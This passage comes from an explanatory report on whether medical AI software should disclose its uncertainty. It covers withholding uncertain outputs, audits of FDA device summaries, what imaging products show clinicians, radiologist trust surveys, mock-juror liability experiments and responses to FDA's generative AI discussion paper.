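FDA's warning concerns image quality, but the same reasoning applies to an uncertainty limit. The program in the first example would be 95% accurate with 200 outputs withheld, and 76% accurate in the worst case, where every withheld output counts as an error. The second figure is too harsh to judge the program by, because a withheld output is not an error if a doctor then makes the right diagnosis. It would also penalise any product that withheld outputs. But a program has usually calculated a prediction before withholding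 it, so the manufacturer can compare the hidden predictions with the diagnoses and replace the worst case with the real figure, here 140 right out of 200.

Manufacturers should do this for separate groups of patients too. In the Utrecht study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Two radiologists would still have read their scans, as they do now. An app for skin disease that rejected 5% of photographs overall but 30% of those showing dark skin would be a more serious problem, especially where no dermatologist was available.

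### Whether a rule about withholding is easier to check

An inspector can quickly confirm that a screen displays a confidence score, but checking whether the score is accurate at every level takes a large study. A rule about withholding could use simpler measures: the share of outputs withheld, and the accuracy of those shown and those hidden. A manufacturer needs about 460 displayed outputs to measure an accuracy of 95% to within 2 percentage points either way. Riley and colleagues recommended 949 patients to check the calibration of their covid-19 model. These figures are for different kinds of product, and either would multiply if the regulator wanted the same precision for small groups.

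Hospitals could also monitor part of such a rule themselves by counting withheld outputs every day, without waiting for diagnoses. If a program that withheld 20% of its outputs in the manufacturer's study withholds 45% in a new hospital, the patients or the equipment probably differ from those in the study. A steady 20% would not rule out problems, since a program can be wrong about unfamiliar patients even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

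This advantage applies mostly to software that gives a label. Nobody can count a sepsis risk of 12% as right or wrong, so a regulator would have to check whether the displayed risks were calibrated, as it would under a rule about displaying uncertainty. The regulator would also have to limit how many outputs a product may withhold, because otherwise a manufacturer could reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest cases. The right limit depends on how well clinicians manage the withheld cases, which differs between a clinic with two radiologists and an emergency department at night.

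These counts also don't show what clinicians do when an output is missing. In the respiratory failure experiment, the outputs to withhold were selected almost perfectly, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. A regulator could use test data alone to check how well a product selects outputs to withhold, but it would need an experiment with clinicians to know whether withholding them protected patients, as it would for a confidence score.

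## What marketed products disclose and what clinicians, patients and jurors say

No regulator clearly requires software to show a confidence figure with each output, so manufacturers largely decide what clinicians see. Their public summaries often omit even basic accuracy figures, and most imaging products give the clinician a flag or mark rather than a number. In a survey of radiologists, about half said they trusted one such product when it agreed with them, but almost none said they trusted it when it disagreed. Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something the software had found, and less harshly if the jurors knew how often the software was wrong.

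### What the public summaries contain

FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 AI devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. Only 24.0% of the summaries reported sensitivity, and 22.0% reported specificity. Even fewer reported positive predictive value (6.2%) or negative predictive value (5.2%).

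These percentages probably make the manufacturers of diagnostic software look worse than they are. The 691 devices include PET/CT scanners with AI features, and nobody would expect a scanner to have a sensitivity for a particular disease. A figure missing from the summary may also be in the product's instructions, though a hospital still comparing products may not have them.

Disclosure is only slightly better for newer devices. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 devices authorized in 2024 and found both sensitivity and specificity reported for 49 of them (29.2%).

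In the most recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and analysed 519 for evidence of six principles of trustworthy AI. They found evidence of robustness in 57.6% of the 519. Uncertainty estimates qualified as evidence of robustness, but the researchers did not count them separately. Stress tests and methods for handling missing data also qualified, and most of the evidence concerned whether the device gave repeatable results, so the share of devices with an uncertainty estimate could be far below 57.6%. The share of analysed summaries with evidence of usability, such as tests with clinicians, fell from 36.2% to 16.2% over the period, which is a bad sign for any display that clinicians have to interpret correctly.

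*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) instead classified what 104 FDA-cleared imaging products show their users. The table compares the four audits.

| Audit | Devices | Main finding | Intervals around accuracy | Uncertainty shown with each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared by July 2023 | Sensitivity in 24.0% of summaries | No count | No count |
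| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | Sensitivity and specificity in 29.2% | Recorded, but no total given | No count |
| Salih and colleagues | 519, from 2021 to 2025 | Some evidence of robustness in 57.6% | No separate count | No separate count |
| McNamara and colleagues | 104 imaging products, from 2016 to 2023 | Most outputs are yes or no | No count | No count |

A regulator could not use these audits to estimate how many products already show uncertainty with each output or how many would have to change under a mandate.

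Readers can sometimes calculate a missing interval. Lin and colleagues found that 46.7% of the summaries gave a sample size, with a median of 300. Suppose 60 of 300 patients had the disease and the software detected it in 54 of them. The sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of about 80% to 95%. A manufacturer that prints "54 of 60" has in effect disclosed this uncertainty, because readers can calculate the interval from those numbers. They can't calculate it from "90% in a study of 300 patients" because they don't know how many of the 300 had the disease.

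Confidence intervals are often already missing at the research stage, before products reach the market. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined every paper on image segmentation (outlining organs or lesions in a scan) from a 2023 medical imaging conference. The papers rarely accounted for variability in performance, and the researchers who examined them admit that their own work often has the same fault.

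A hospital could also look for the figures in journals, but it would not always find them. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 39.4% of the American devices. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* reports that van Leeuwen and colleagues found peer-reviewed performance information for 36 of 100 AI products with a CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a device in the European Union. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 devices to a registered trial that follows patients forward in time.

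Information about subgroups is also scarce, although subgroup estimates tend to have the widest intervals. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* audited the devices that FDA had listed by August 2024. According to RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, just over half of the devices had a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups.

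Manufacturers differ widely in how much they publish. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 imaging products on their public documentation. Vara, whose software the German breast screening study used, came first with 60.9% of the available points, and SenseCare Lung came last with 6.4%. The documentation specified what data the product needs and what it predicts for all 14 products. It disclosed where the training data came from for only five, and it gave the number of examples of each diagnosis for only five. Without that number, a buyer cannot tell whether the software learned a rare disease from 20 cases or 2,000. The score measures documentation, though, so a product with a low score may still be accurate.

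Hospitals that test software on their own patients depend less on the manufacturer's figures, but many hospitals do not do this testing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy, and another in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI had assessed it.

### What the clinician sees

Of the 104 products that McNamara and colleagues classified, 59% were for triage. Triage software flags a suspicious scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner, but does not mark the suspicious area. Another 19% marked possible lesions for the radiologist to check. Most of the others helped with diagnosis, for instance by giving a suspicion score from 1 to 10 or a category such as "high". Yes-or-no outputs were by far the most common, and numerical scores were about three times as common as categories.

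Software that gives a yes-or-no output has usually computed a number first. Suppose a triage program rates each scan from 0 to 100 and flags those rated 50 or above. A scan rated 51 gets the same flag as one rated 99. The manufacturer could easily show the rating, but if it isn't calibrated, radiologists might misread it as the percent chance that the scan is abnormal.

A US rule requires the labelling of triage software to include statistical uncertainty, but the radiologist still sees only the flag. A missing flag can also mislead. The FDA has written to remind healthcare providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

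Some products explain their output, most by showing where in the image the software found something. Five describe the finding in words such as "round", five give a measurement such as its size, and one retrieves similar cases. A radiologist can use a mark on the image to check the software's work, but the mark doesn't show how uncertain the output is.

ImmunoScore's screen shows a score, a risk band and the contributing measurements, which is more than most of these imaging products show. Vara MG shows the radiologist only a "normal" tag, an alert or nothing. Neither gives the clinician a probability that its output for this patient is wrong.

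A hospital might also get a confidence warning from a separate program. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes a monitor that checks each result from a program that detects bleeding in the brain, so that doctors know how confident they can be in it. The paper notes that few guidelines cover how to tell users that a model is less confident than usual. If such monitors work, hospitals could add warnings to products whose manufacturers provide none. A disclosure rule would then have to settle whether the monitor's maker or the original manufacturer is responsible for a misleading warning.

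### What clinicians and patients say

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. About half (50.8%) agreed that they trusted the tool when it matched their own interpretation. Only two (3.1%) agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and software cannot correct many of doctors' mistakes if they trust it only when it agrees with them.

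Radiologists' stated trust in AI may not match their behaviour. The remote radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested moved their estimates towards the AI's probabilities, although the dermatologists who adopted only 10% of correct advice acted more in line with the radiologists' survey answers. Doctors may also have good reason to distrust a particular tool.

False alarms were the clearest complaint. Only 18.5% of the surveyed radiologists agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. As with the sepsis alarm described earlier, even an accurate tool raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. A confidence score would help only if it were lower for false alarms than for correct alerts, so that radiologists could check the alerts most likely to be correct first.

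The questions about transparency in broader surveys are too general to guide a rule. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 73.1% of clinicians regarded biases or a lack of trust or transparency as a critical barrier to using AI. A clinician could have given that answer because of secret training data, unfair results or a missing confidence score, and each problem would need a different remedy.

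Patients may not know that software contributed to their care. The same review reports that patients are unsure how they will be told about the use of AI in their treatment. A confidence score on the doctor's screen would not solve this, because patients would learn of it only if the doctor told them. Riley and colleagues quote a sarcoma patient's relative who wanted to know how reliable a survival estimate was, but some patients may prefer a plain recommendation.

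Asking people what they want is also a poor way to choose a format. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants trusted the software's probabilities even on the logic questions, where the probabilities did not help them. A manufacturer that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore keep an unhelpful display.

### How mock jurors judged a radiologist

A doctor who overrides software also has to consider how a court would judge the decision if it turned out to be wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises an experiment on this question by Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest.

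The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used AI, which either had or had not found the abnormality, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table gives the results the university reports for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
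|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but about 50% more participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI is perfect, and says that those who learn otherwise have more sympathy for radiologists who disagree with it.

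The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the software's negative results that are wrong. If the software clears 900 scans and 9 of them show bleeding, the rate is 1%. It is an average for the software and doesn't show whether this particular bleed was easy to see, yet it reduced the share who sided with the plaintiff by about 17 percentage points.

Manufacturers seldom publish the false omission rate, the figure that helped the radiologist here. It is 100% minus the negative predictive value, which Lin and colleagues found in only 5.2% of summaries. An expert witness could calculate the rate from the sensitivity, the specificity and how common bleeding is, but most summaries also omit sensitivity and specificity. The experiment therefore supports disclosing performance in the labelling. It did not test a confidence score for the individual scan.

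In a 2026 follow-up, the researchers kept the same hypothetical case but changed how the radiologist worked, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, but only 53% faulted one who had read it twice. Reading every scan twice would take up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

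AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict what would happen in real cases, and that a second reading might not reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Real jurors also hear witnesses from both sides and discuss the case, so the percentages could be quite different in court. The comparison between versions is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned a version.

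### What this does to incentives

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may be safest agreeing with the software. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Radiology Business that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Fear of a lawsuit could also change treatment decisions. In the earlier sepsis example, a missed case was nine times as bad as an unneeded treatment, which put the treatment threshold at 10%. Suppose the risk of being sued makes the doctor count a missed case as 50% worse when the software has raised an alarm. The threshold falls to 1/(1 + 13.5), or about 7%, and patients with risks between 7% and 10% get treatment that does them more harm than good on average.

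Disclosure could help or hurt doctors in court. Telling jurors the software's error rate made them more lenient, so doctors have a selfish reason to want that figure in the labelling. A confidence score beside each result might help a doctor who overrode an output marked "55% confident" but hurt one who overrode an output marked "98%". *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. A lawyer could find the score there years later. A doctor who knew this might rely too much on the software, following every high score even if it was badly calibrated.

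A manufacturer that publishes an error rate in its labelling is at a commercial disadvantage if competitors do not publish theirs, though doctors may prefer its product because overriding it would be easier to defend. Flagging more scans can reduce the number of cases the software misses, but radiologists then have to dismiss more false alarms, and the mock-juror results suggest that each dismissed flag could become evidence against them. Publishing the share of flags that are wrong would let buyers see this trade-off before choosing a product.

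Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for a bad outcome involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. If manufacturers shared the liability, they would have more reason to make their confidence scores accurate and less reason to use them as disclaimers.

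### Responses to FDA's paper on generative AI

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper invited comments on how devices should handle uncertainty. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. No FDA-authorised generative AI device was yet on the American market, so the commenters were mostly anticipating problems rather than describing experience with authorised products.

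The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that include device manufacturers, AI model developers and healthcare systems, so it has an interest in predictable rules and low costs. In its letter of 19 October (2026), it objects to testing a device for general "competency" and asks FDA to evaluate the specific tasks the device is meant to perform. It says the evaluation should identify where the system works reliably, where it does not, and "what uncertainties remain". This would produce much of the information needed for a disclosure in the labelling, but would not by itself put that information on the clinician's screen.

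The Chamber also wants FDA to consider the harm of sending patients to a doctor unnecessarily, as well as the harm of not sending those who need one. This is a sound principle for any rule about uncertainty. A chatbot that told everyone with a headache to go to an emergency department would never miss a stroke, but it would be useless to patients and would overwhelm hospitals.

The Chamber also warns that if a small difference in how FDA characterises a device leads to much heavier regulation, manufacturers may design around the category boundaries instead of the risks. FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support created a similar problem by giving developers a reason to remove probabilities from their products. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but the incentive it describes is real. If FDA required confidence scores only for software that directs the user to act, a company could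 reword "start antibiotics" as "consider antibiotics" and leave the score out.

The American Medical Association, which represents the physicians who would have to use any uncertainty display and might be sued, calls for "risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible medical device innovation". One could use this principle to argue for a confidence score on a sepsis alarm and against one on a program that suggests routine follow-up, since a mistake about sepsis can kill within hours. But the principle does not establish whether a score is the right protection in either case.

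Elad Walach, chief executive of Aidoc, which is developing software to interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Sharif Vakili, chief executive of UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits, praised the paper and told the publication that without FDA's leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules. A company that sells nationally saves money by designing one display instead of several. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman said most generative AI companies are avoiding FDA-regulated uses until the agency clarifies what it will require.

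People outside the industry put more weight on what happens after a product goes on sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well. Her concern applies to confidence scores too, because they can lose their calibration over time.

Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. These products can give patients confident medical answers with no clinician there to question them, and FDA does not currently regulate them as devices. A rule about clinical decision support software would not cover them, so even if a hospital's software disclosed its uncertainty to a patient, a chatbot at home could still answer without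 doing so.
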